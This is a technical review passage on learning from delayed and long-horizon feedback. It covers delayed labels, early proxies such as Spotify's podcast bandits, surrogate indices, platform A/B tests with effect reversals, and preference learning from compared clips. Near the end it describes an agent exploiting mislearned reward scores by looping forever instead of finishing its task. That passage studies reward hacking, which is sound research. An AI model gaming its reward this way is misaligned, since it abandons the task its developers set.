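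*Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) separated the effect of missing labels from other reasons why late outcomes might be hard to predict. It compared an ordinary model with an "oracle" that had the true labels without any delay. The oracle did somewhat worse on purchases that took longer, so these were harder to predict even when labels arrived immediately, perhaps because slow buyers are less typical. But the ordinary model fell further behind the oracle as the delay grew, because late purchases were more often mislabelled as failures in its training data.

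Some feedback never arrives. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) considers an AI memory system that decides which facts about a user to keep. The system may later receive feedback on whether a fact it kept was useful, but it never receives feedback on a fact it discarded. It therefore has to keep some facts that it predicts will be useless, to test those predictions.

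### Learning from early signs

A long wait matters less if something that happens early predicts the final result. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, give the example of an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks people will finish within 90 days. New books appear every day, and the shop may have to make many predictions about a popular one before anyone has had 90 days to read it. But after one day, it can see how far each buyer has read.

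Mann and colleagues split the task into two predictions. One model uses the book and the customer to predict how far the customer will have read after a day. Another uses that early progress to predict whether they will finish. The first model can learn about a new book within days. Results for the second still take 90 days to arrive, but it can combine them across all books, so it doesn't have to be trained from scratch for each new one.

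Regret measures how much worse the forecasts are than the best possible ones. N is the number of different cases the system may meet, or the number of books in the simplest version. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret grows as D + N with the two-step method, but can grow as D × N with the direct method, which ignores early progress. With a delay D of 1,000 predictions and N = 500 books, that is 1,500 compared with 500,000. The difference is greatest when predictions come in bursts, one new book after another. If customers asked about all the books in a steady random mix, the direct method's regret would also grow as D + N.

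The method assumes that people who have read equally far are equally likely to finish, whatever the book. That is doubtful, since someone a third of the way through a thriller is probably more likely to finish than someone a third of the way through a textbook. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction that depends on the book. In tests on engagement with online marketplace items and on software activity on GitHub, the corrected version did better than both the simple two-step method and the direct one.

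Vernade and colleagues extended the idea to bandits whose environment changes. For example, a book's popularity may rise and fall quickly, while the share of downloaders who go on to read it perhaps stays the same. Their algorithm estimates download rates from recent data only and reading rates from all past data. After each change it has to relearn only the download rates, and downloads are observed immediately. The long delay therefore slows learning only once, however often popularity changes.

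Esposito and colleagues worked out when early observations reduce regret in the worst case. In their model, each choice leads immediately to one of S possible states, and the final loss depends only on that state. If the link between state and loss can change arbitrarily, the regret is still of order √((K + D)T), so the early observations don't help. If the link is stable, the rate is

√((K + min{S, D})T).

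The early states therefore help only if there are fewer of them than rounds of delay. With 10 options, 5 states and a delay of 6,000 rounds, they reduce this quantity by a factor of 20. With 8,000 states they would not reduce it at all, because the algorithm would see most states too rarely to learn what they lead to.

The study assistant could give its students a weekly quiz and sort the scores into five bands. If students in a given band later get similar exam grades year after year, the assistant can use the quiz scores to judge a new plan within weeks. But by Goodhart's law, the scores may stop predicting exam grades if the assistant starts coaching students for the quiz.

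### New podcasts on Spotify

Spotify uses early signs to recommend new podcasts that people will keep listening to. It measures continued listening by the number of days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it, so the full measurement isn't available for a show that came out less than 60 days ago. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this problem in *Impatient Bandits*, and Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) extended it in a longer paper of the same name.

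The method learns from older shows how listening on early days relates to listening on later ones. As each day's data on a new show comes in, the method uses Bayes' rule to combine it with that relationship and estimate the show's 60-day total and how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that older shows average 3 days of listening in the first week and 10 over the full period, and that each extra day in the first week goes with 4 more over the full period. If a new show averages 4 days in its first week, its forecast should rise from 10 towards 14. With only ten listeners, much of the difference may be luck, so the model might raise the forecast to 12. With a thousand, it would raise the forecast to nearly 14.

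The bandit algorithm uses Thompson sampling. For each show, it randomly draws a value that is plausible given the data so far, then recommends the show with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes recommends shows whose value is uncertain, but soon stops recommending clearly weak ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that early information multiplies the bound on regret by exp(−V), where V measures how much that information reveals about a show's true long-term value, so a V of 0.69 halves the bound.

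The algorithm was tested in simulations based on 8.77 million records of real listening. Its forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. With 200 shows to choose from, its regret was only slightly higher than that of an imaginary algorithm that had all 60 days of results at once. An algorithm that waited for full results did much worse during the first 60 days. One that used only whether users came back on the second day kept accumulating regret at a high rate, because second-day returns predicted lasting interest too poorly.

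The algorithm needed the history of older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that history with an uninformative starting assumption, the algorithm did about as badly as the one that waited. Spotify had already waited for feedback on those older shows, and the method let it reuse what it had learned.

The company then ran a two-month A/B test that randomly assigned hundreds of millions of users to different versions of the service. Both versions ranked shows on a shelf of podcasts that the user hadn't tried. One learned only from complete 60-day records and gave every new show the same default score for lasting appeal. The other used the early data.

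| Change per recommendation shown | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users starting a show | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The new version showed recent releases about as often as before, so the gains came from choosing better ones and matching them to the right listeners. Spotify later adopted the method for all users. But the version in the test ranked shows by their average forecast and didn't deliberately try out uncertain ones, so the results support the forecasting model more than the bandit algorithm. The gain for new shows was large partly because the older version had so little information about them. And 60 days of listening is still engagement, so the test didn't measure whether people were glad to have formed the habit.

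More recent systems also rely on early signals. *DMRL* (2026) predicts the long-term rewards of changes to an advertising system from what users do soon afterwards. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) covers push notifications, where purchases come far too late to train a bandit algorithm directly. Developers must choose a faster signal before they start, and the paper proposes a series of checks for choosing one. According to the paper, some of the risks come specifically from replacing a late outcome with a faster one, while others arise whenever developers judge a new policy from old data and get worse with delay.

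### More users don't shorten the wait

Zhang and colleagues' analysis also shows which kinds of difficulty come from delay. Suppose early signals are useless, m users arrive each day and full results take d days. Apart from a small rounding error, the average regret per user over T days is then at most

a · d/T + b/√(Tm),

where a and b depend on how many options there are and how much their results vary. The second term is the ordinary cost of learning from noisy results. A hundred times as many users would cut it to a tenth. The first term is the cost of waiting, and the number of users doesn't appear in it.

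Delay therefore increases the calendar time needed to learn a preference but not the number of labels, because a late result is as informative as an immediate one once it arrives. More time also removes any error that delay causes, since both terms shrink to zero as T grows. These conclusions depend on the late signal being accurate, the system being able to tell a pending result from a failure, and the best choice staying the same in the meantime.

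Calendar time matters more when learning has to happen in stages. Once the developer has used one batch of grades to change the assistant, the assistant may write plans unlike any those students tried. The Pong agents trained only on early comparisons had this problem. Developers can collect immediate ratings every day as the assistant changes, but if grades take six months to arrive, they can collect new ones only twice a year.

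## Predicting long-run effects from short experiments

Spotify could forecast how long people would keep listening to a new podcast because it had complete records for older ones. Forecasting is harder when a company changes the service itself, for example by replacing its ranking algorithm, because nobody has used the new version for a year. Companies usually run an A/B test for a few days or weeks and assume that the effects they see will roughly continue.

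If that assumption usually holds, a long horizon adds little difficulty, since people's early behaviour already reveals most of what a company needs to know. But if early and late effects often have opposite signs, a developer who learns from early data may make a service worse while believing it is improving. Large platforms have much of the evidence on this question, because they run thousands of experiments a year and continue a few of them for months or years.

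### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as when doctors judge a cancer drug by tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one forecast. The method needs data from a new experiment, which has early measurements but no long-run results, and historical records, which have both. Researchers use the records to fit a model that predicts the long-run result from the early measurements, then apply it to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average prediction for people who received the change and the average for those who didn't.

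Suppose a company tests a new version of the study assistant. In past records, each extra point on the first month's quizzes goes with 2 more exam marks, and each extra hour of study a week goes with 1 more. If the new version raises quiz scores by 1.5 points and study time by half an hour a week, the forecast is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 more exam marks.

The forecast is correct on average under three conditions. First, the two groups must be similar at the start, which random assignment ensures. Second, the change must affect the outcome only through what the early measurements capture. Students with the same quiz scores and study hours must then get the same grade on average, whichever version they used. Prentice proposed this surrogacy condition for medical trials in 1989. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome in the new experiment the same way they did in the historical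 records. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

These two data sets can't show whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because nobody in them has both a known treatment and a long-run result. If either condition fails and the outcome can take any value, the data alone are consistent with every long-run effect. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. For example, if comparability holds and the new assistant affects grades by at most 2 marks in ways that quizzes and study hours miss, the forecast is off by at most 2 marks, apart from sampling error.

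Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this figure from only the first few quarters of Riverside's results, using a model fitted to 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

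| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first but faded, so simply extending the effect from the first six quarters would have predicted almost twice the true effect. The index came much closer because it used the other sites' records to relate employment, earnings and welfare payments in the early quarters to employment over the full nine years. But with only one quarter of data, it estimated about a sixth of the true effect. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year result. They propose building a library of surrogates that have worked for particular kinds of programme, for later studies to reuse.

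### When clicks rise and use falls

Suppose half of a news app's users are keen and half are casual. Keen users click on 8 stories a day and, six months later, open the app on 20 days a month. Casual users click on 2 stories a day and, six months later, open the app on 8 days a month. A model fitted to these records predicts 2 more days of use a month for each extra daily click.

The company now tests misleading headlines. Everyone clicks on one more story a day, so the model forecasts 2 more days of use. But the stories disappoint people, and six months later they open the app on 1 fewer day. This is called the surrogate paradox. The change improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogates tend to have better outcomes, but the change makes the outcome worse.

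The forecast fails for two reasons. First, keenness makes users both click more and stay longer, but misleading headlines don't make anyone keener. Second, the headlines put people off in a way that clicks don't record. Either problem alone could mislead the company. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unmeasured trait such as keenness can break the surrogacy condition even when the change affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements.

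Additional measurements often help. Athey and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. If the company also records how long visitors stay on its website, it can detect many of these clicks. Similarly, using several tests instead of one reduces the risk of rewarding a school for "teaching to the test".

A company can also correct its forecasts with real outcomes from people who joined the experiment early. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) compares this approach with the ordinary surrogate index, which is uncorrected and so keeps any bias in its prediction model. The company still has to wait for the early participants' results.

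### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Netflix has checked how often a short test would lead to a different decision from a longer one. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 A/B tests of its personalisation algorithms. The tests had 1,098 arms in total, each trying a new version on a separate group of users. For each arm, they measured the average effect over 63 days and also forecast it using only the same metric's values from the first 14 days.

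The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every version with a significant benefit, 79% of the launches based on 14 days of data would also have passed the 63-day test (the forecast's precision). The forecast's recall was 65%, so for every 100 versions that passed the 63-day test, it would have launched 65, along with about 17 others that didn't pass. None of those others was significantly harmful over 63 days.

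The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of arms showed no significant effect over 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed with the longer test about 79% of the time. The 95% figure also doesn't quite fit the others in the paper. The 14-day forecast showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, compared with 79% for direct measurement, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of arms, which limits their agreement to 92.5%.

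The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to make the forecast, which are 22% of the period. Suppose a new version raises viewing by 10 minutes a day for two weeks and then lowers it by 2 minutes a day. By day 63, people have been watching less for seven weeks. But the average for the whole period is still up by about 0.7 minutes a day, so an early forecast of a benefit would look correct.

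Short tests may still be the better choice for a company like Netflix. At 65% recall, it would need to run about 53% more tests at two weeks than at two months to get the same total gain, and the shorter cycle would allow up to four times as many. This calculation assumes that the gains from different launches add up and that the extra ideas are as good as the current ones. It is less useful to someone who needs to know whether a particular change does harm.

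Many of the null results may also come from real effects that were too small to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, reports that most product changes at a subscription service affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. Experimenters often have the retention figures by the end of the test, so the difficulty is the weak signal rather than the delay. Chou therefore combines retention with a more sensitive early measure, and gives retention more weight as the experiment gets larger.

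### What the platforms have learned

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that a change's short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, but found none.

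The size of an effect changes more often. When Pinterest tested badges, the number of daily users initially rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. A ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If such an effect builds up at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test would measure a little over a quarter of it.

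Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same metric the company cares about in the long run. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the right decision, which is an easier standard than predicting the size of an effect. They distrusted elaborate indices, because managers lose confidence in a number when nobody can explain why it changed.

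The simple surrogate works less well for rare events, such as travel bookings, and for revenue that a company can raise now at the expense of later revenue. After the first month, the surrogate index in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18-month revenue. Targeting customers by their revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

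Companies with many completed long experiments can learn from those directly. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, the rule linking early metrics to late metrics would be the same as the rule linking early effects to late effects. The two rules clearly differed in the DoorDash data (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). Hartog and colleagues therefore predict each long-run effect from the early and late effects of similar past experiments.

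Their theory assumes that each experiment is large enough for chance differences between users to be negligible. In smaller experiments, chance can create a false link between early and late results. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both results will look good even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that analysts can reproduce this false link by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated.

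The workshop participants, who judged reversals to be rare, had access to a great deal of private data, but they acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop obviously bad changes early and save long tests for important changes, so experiments that run for months are not typical. Once a company launches a promising change to everyone, it also usually loses the comparison group that could reveal a later reversal. However, participants thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because surprising results are more interesting.

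A permanent change also keeps affecting people after the test ends, so early measurements can't capture its whole effect. Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. A team might learn that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days, which could raise activity on day 7 without raising it on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, although even a few of them can show whether a surrogate works for similar changes.

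### Effects that changed direction

The workshop identified three kinds of change that are more likely to cause reversals: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing changes. The best-documented cases concern quality. Several come from an earlier industry workshop described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

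YouTube pushed "trashy" and tabloid-like videos further down its rankings. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group without the change.

Facebook tried the opposite on a random group of users by removing some of the quality terms from its ranking formula, most importantly those dealing with clickbait and "ad farms". After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. Comparisons this long are hard to interpret because companies keep changing their services, so the later gap may not come entirely from the terms removed at the start.

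Facebook also tested sending people only the notifications most relevant to them. The time they spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) attributes this to people visiting more of their own accord once Facebook interrupted them less.

Microsoft deliberately showed some users of its search engine, Bing, less relevant results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same tasks, which a company could easily mistake for greater interest. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

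All these reversals took longer to appear than a typical A/B test lasts, and Facebook reported its two after one and two years. A 63-day study like Netflix's could therefore miss such reversals even if they were fairly common. The evidence for the reversals is also rough. Much of it comes from short company statements and leaked documents, and the two workshop papers aren't independent, since they share authors and some examples.

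An experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, provides much more detailed evidence of a slow effect, although this one never changed direction. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost 35 million listeners heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Advertising 1% more reduced listening by about 0.02% early on and by 0.07% at the end. The effects took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a one-month test would have found the right direction but only about a third of the effect.

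How long an effect takes to stabilise also depends on the outcome measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users. The effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, as in the first experiment, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effects of advertising from ordinary records of 18 million listeners in the control group. In the experiment, one more advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. From the records, they estimated a reduction of 3.5% with a simple comparison of listeners, and 6.3% and 11.5% with more elaborate methods. One likely reason for the overestimates is that Pandora limits how often each person hears the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours use up the available advertisements and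 then hear fewer per hour, so advertising appears to reduce listening more than it does.

The observational methods suggested that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment it increased them. The same kind of bias could affect any surrogate index that relies on ordinary records of behaviour.

### What the slow effects have in common

In the reversals, the change affected the early measurement directly. A notification prompts a visit, a misleading headline attracts a click, and a poor search result leads to another search. The later effect came from people deciding whether the service was worth coming back to, which they could do only after using it for a while. Pandora's results fit this explanation too. Only about 18% of the fall in listening came from people listening less on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not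 at all.

Time matters here because people need repeated experience to find out that a service has become worse. But a company doesn't necessarily have to wait that long. YouTube had classified the videos as trashy before it changed their ranking, and that judgement correctly indicated the direction of the long-run effect, while three weeks of watch time did not. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In such cases, a quick question about quality may predict later use better than a few more weeks of data on behaviour.

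Apart from the job programme, the long-run outcomes in these studies are ones that matter to companies, mostly use and revenue. Like return visits to a video feed, they don't necessarily show what people want. For example, Pandora's advertising raised the number of paid subscriptions by making the free service worse. Judged by subscriptions, the advertising was a success, but many of the new subscribers were probably paying to avoid it.

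There is much less evidence on well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift well-being, political polarisation and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with its new ranking system and those who had kept the old one for six months. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000. With smaller samples, a company could survey people after a week and again after a year and still not know whether the two effects had the same sign.

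## Comparing whole sequences of behaviour

Long episodes may cause difficulties even when the outcome delay is short. If two coding agents each take 300 steps to fix a bug, someone comparing recordings of them has to weigh 600 steps before giving a single answer.

### What one answer reveals

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained gives each step of a clip its own reward. To predict which of two clips a person will prefer, it adds up the rewards in each and puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula,

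P(A preferred) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and R_A and R_B are the two totals. If the totals are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A is ahead by 1 it gives 73%, and if A is ahead by 3 it gives 95%. The formula doesn't discount, so it assumes that people don't mind when in a clip the good and bad moments come.

When a rater chooses between two sequences of behaviour, the answer carries at most one bit of information, whether the sequences last two seconds or two months. The rater also compares the sequences as wholes, not step by step. If exactly one of an agent's 1,024 steps was a mistake, a learner needs at least ten such answers to find it, even if the rater never errs. Working out which steps caused a result is called credit assignment, and longer sequences have more steps to consider.

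Real raters make mistakes, which we can model by dividing the difference in totals by s, the scale of the rater's noise. Suppose A is truly better by 1. With s = 1, raters choose A 73% of the time, but with s = 10 they choose it only 52.5% of the time. By a standard statistical bound, about 28 answers are enough to be 95% sure that the majority is right when s = 1, and about 2,400, or 86 times as many, are enough when s = 10.

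Whether longer sequences are harder to compare depends on how the difference between them is spread across the steps. Suppose a rater makes independent errors of scale 1 at each step. Over 100 steps these partly cancel, so the total error has a scale of about 10. If sequence A is better than B by 1 at a single step and equal everywhere else, the total difference is still 1, and the developer needs 86 times as many labels as if raters saw only that step. But if A is better by 0.1 at every step, the total difference grows to 10, so raters choose A 73% of the time when they see all 100 steps and 52.5% of the time when they see one. Length therefore does the most harm when the difference that matters is confined to a small part of the sequence, such as one dangerous command in a long, otherwise ordinary run.

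### Short clips and longer ones

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more useful per clip but much less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed rose roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clips in that range, and settled on one or two seconds.

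They also compared clips with single frames in the robot tasks, and concluded that they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. But software that knew the true reward gave all the answers in that test. Because software doesn't get confused or tired, the test shows that a clip contains more information than a frame, but it doesn't show whether people judge clips more reliably. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for comparing single moments, because these comparisons are easy to collect and give a richer training signal than rankings of whole sequences. Both views can be right, since the best length depends on whether a developer pays for answers or for viewing time.

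Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of a robot. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. We can't tell from these figures which approach taught the system more per hour of human time.

Human noise was modest with clips this short. In the robot tasks, people's answers were at least half as useful as the same number of perfect answers, and in one task they were more useful. In the Atari games, a set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of perfect answers 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference, which limits predicted agreement to 95%. These effects are far smaller than the 86-fold increase in the example, but we can't tell from clips of one or two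 seconds how quickly noise would grow over an hour-long recording.

Raters also disagree about short material. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that raters have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness to chatbot replies, and that their judgements often differ. A long conversation gives raters more to disagree about, but an unclear principle would cause disagreement over a single sentence too.

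### Why longer episodes need not be harder

There is no rater noise when the environment supplies the rewards. Wang and colleagues studied this setting with the total reward per episode capped at 1, and refuted Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture that the number of episodes needed for learning must grow at least in proportion to episode length.

For example, a student might be either rested or tired each day and choose either to revise or to take the day off. This gives only four combinations to learn about. A 10-day episode provides 10 observations of what these combinations lead to, and a 180-day episode provides 180. The longer task requires more planning, but it also provides more data about the same four combinations.

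The first of the proof's two main parts is a shortlist of plans. A plan can specify a different choice for each situation on each day, so even this small example has 4^180 possible plans. Wang and colleagues round every probability and reward to a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of possible worlds. They then put the best plan for each of these worlds on the shortlist. The real world is close to one of the rounded ones, so at least one plan on the list is nearly the best. Longer episodes require a finer grid and a longer list. But the number of episodes needed to test every plan on the list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, which is why the final result contains the logarithm of the episode length.

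The second part tests many plans with the same data. The algorithm records what followed each time it took a given action in a given situation. To test a new plan, it starts at the beginning and uses the next unused record for each choice the plan makes, which produces a realistic episode without running one. It runs a new episode only when a plan is too likely to exhaust the records. Such a plan must visit some situation more often than earlier plans did, so the new episode adds records that were lacking, and there is a bound on how often this happens.

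Wang and colleagues suspected that some growth with length was unavoidable. But Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed it completely, at the price of a number of episodes that rises exponentially with the number of situations. Five years later, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, greatly reduced that price. With S situations, A actions and K episodes, their algorithm's total loss compared with the best plan is at most about

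√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term matches the best achievable rate for problems that last only one step. So after enough episodes, a long task is no harder in this sense than a one-step task with the same situations and actions.

But "enough" can be a very large number. With 10 situations and 5 actions, the second term is 12.5 billion. Since an episode can lose at most 1, the guarantee isn't useful until the algorithm has run more than 12.5 billion episodes. The algorithm may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

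The result also requires actions to have the same effects throughout an episode. If a day of revision in March works differently from one in May, a longer episode adds new facts to learn instead of more data about old ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that the loss must then grow, in general, with the square root of the episode length. To keep the average loss per episode constant, the number of episodes must rise in proportion to their length, as Jiang and Agarwal had expected.

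Other bounds still grow with length, including those in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026), which covers problems where losses can change arbitrarily between episodes. For systems that describe situations by their features instead of listing them, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that one algorithm has a bound that doesn't depend on length, while some other existing bounds grow with the fifth power of length. These bounds are upper limits on the loss, so one that grows with length may reflect a weak proof rather than a harder problem, as the history of the conjecture illustrates.

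### From tables to language models

The most important assumption, that the same situations keep recurring, fails for language models. A model's situation is the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10^50 possible texts just ten items long. The text also gets longer at every step, so no situation recurs within an episode, and a longer answer doesn't give the model repeated practice at the same few choices. The model can still learn from similar texts, but how well this works depends on the model and isn't covered by the theorem.

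Zhou and colleagues also assume that the algorithm is given the reward for every action and has to learn only how actions change the world. Nearly the opposite is true for a model writing a single reply, where the effect of adding a word to the text is known exactly but nobody can write down how good the result is.

Ordinary statistics can roughly estimate how many comparisons it takes to learn the reward instead. Suppose a sequence's total reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as the number of tests a coding agent passes and the number of files it changes. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to d and doesn't directly depend on the number of steps. With ten features, a developer would need about as many comparisons for 1,000-step runs as for 10-step runs, provided the totals differ by similar amounts and the raters are equally noisy.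 If every step had its own weight, the longer runs would need about a hundred times as many.

Long sequences can also differ by too much for raters' choices to be very informative. When A is better by 1, the share of raters who choose B shows roughly how large the gap is. When A is better by 10, almost everyone chooses A, and the developer learns little about whether the gap is 10 or 20. Each answer then contains about 4,300 times less statistical information about the size of the gap than when A is better by 1. The theorems rule this problem out by assuming that the total reward is scaled to stay below 1.

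### Rewards so far, or prospects

So far, the total in the Bradley–Terry formula has been the reward within the sequence. But someone who watches a short clip may care more about where it is heading. A clip from the middle of a chess game contains neither a win nor a loss, so a rater who counted only the reward within the clip would be indifferent between a brilliant move and a blunder.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the total reward within a clip its partial return. They propose that people instead judge a clip's regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible decisions from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results,

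regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the agent can still earn from a given situation. The chance that a person prefers A is then σ(regret of B − regret of A).

Two clips of the student's week both start from a situation worth 50. In clip A, she goes out every night and gains 2 in enjoyment, but her prospects at the end of the week are worth only 45. In clip B, she revises, which loses her 1 in enjoyment but leaves her with prospects worth 51. A's partial return is 3 higher than B's, so the formula predicts that 95% of raters will choose going out. If the formula uses regret instead, it predicts that 95% will choose revising, because A's regret is 3 and B's is 0. Both clips last a week, but only the regret calculation includes the effect on her exam.

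When chance affects the outcome, regret measures the quality of the decision and excludes luck. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return, but buying the ticket still counts as a mistake under regret.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten map. Reaching the destination scores +50, hitting a sheep scores −50, and each move usually scores −1 or −2. They taught people these values and showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made.

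The regret model is clearly ahead, but it still predicts people's choices only weakly. A more direct test supports the main idea, because among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects.

Knox and colleagues also used people's answers to train the van. The partial-return model at first did worse than driving at random, so they collected extra comparisons specifically to help it. With these included, the regret model still produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model when there were fewer than about 90 preferences. Both models always did so with about 180 or more.

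### What a fixed clip can hide

Clips can be very short if people judge them by regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons are enough to identify the best behaviour, even if each clip shows only a single step. If people judge by partial return instead, clips of any fixed length can be too short.

Suppose the van can give up, for a penalty of 10, or take a ten-step route to its destination. In one version of the game, each step has a penalty of 0.9, so the route's total is 9 and it is worth taking. In another, each step has a penalty of 1.1, so the total is 11 and giving up is better. A rater sees clips of nine steps, with total penalties of 8.1 or 9.9. Both are less than 10, so a rater who always chooses the smaller penalty prefers driving to giving up in both versions, and we can't tell from her answers which version she has in mind.

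Some noise in her judgement would help. If she follows the Bradley–Terry formula, she prefers driving 87% of the time in the first version and 52.5% in the second, so a developer with enough answers can work out the penalty per step. A ten-step clip would also solve the problem.

Another gap appears in tasks that can end early, and noise doesn't help with it. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change comparisons between equally long clips. But if the true reward is −1 for each step until the van arrives, adding 2 turns this into +1, and the van then does best by never arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making all their tasks run for a fixed time.

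The proof in favour of regret makes the demanding assumption that the rater judging a clip knows the best course of action and what it would earn. The learner can then consider only single steps because the rater has already done the long-range planning. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic where people have less expertise. They designed their map so that the best route was hard to see from most positions, and regret still predicted people's choices better. But those people could see the whole map and knew what everything on it was worth.

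### Mistaking regret for reward

Most preference-learning software assumes that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. The software then learns each action's advantage, which is zero for the best available action and negative for the others, but treats it as a reward.

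If the software learns the advantages exactly, the mistake is harmless. An agent can earn at most zero in total, and it does so by taking the best action every time. The agent also learns faster, because each score already includes the action's later consequences and the agent doesn't have to discover them.

In practice the scores contain errors, and even small ones can have large effects. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating the loop and never finishing the task. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will always try to finish, even when carrying on would be better. In 1,080 simulated runs, the sign of the best loop's total was a good predictor of whether the mistake would help or hurt. Developers can avoid the problem by having the agent take the highest-scoring action at each step, or by including clips that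 continue past the end of the task, which pulls the best scores towards zero.

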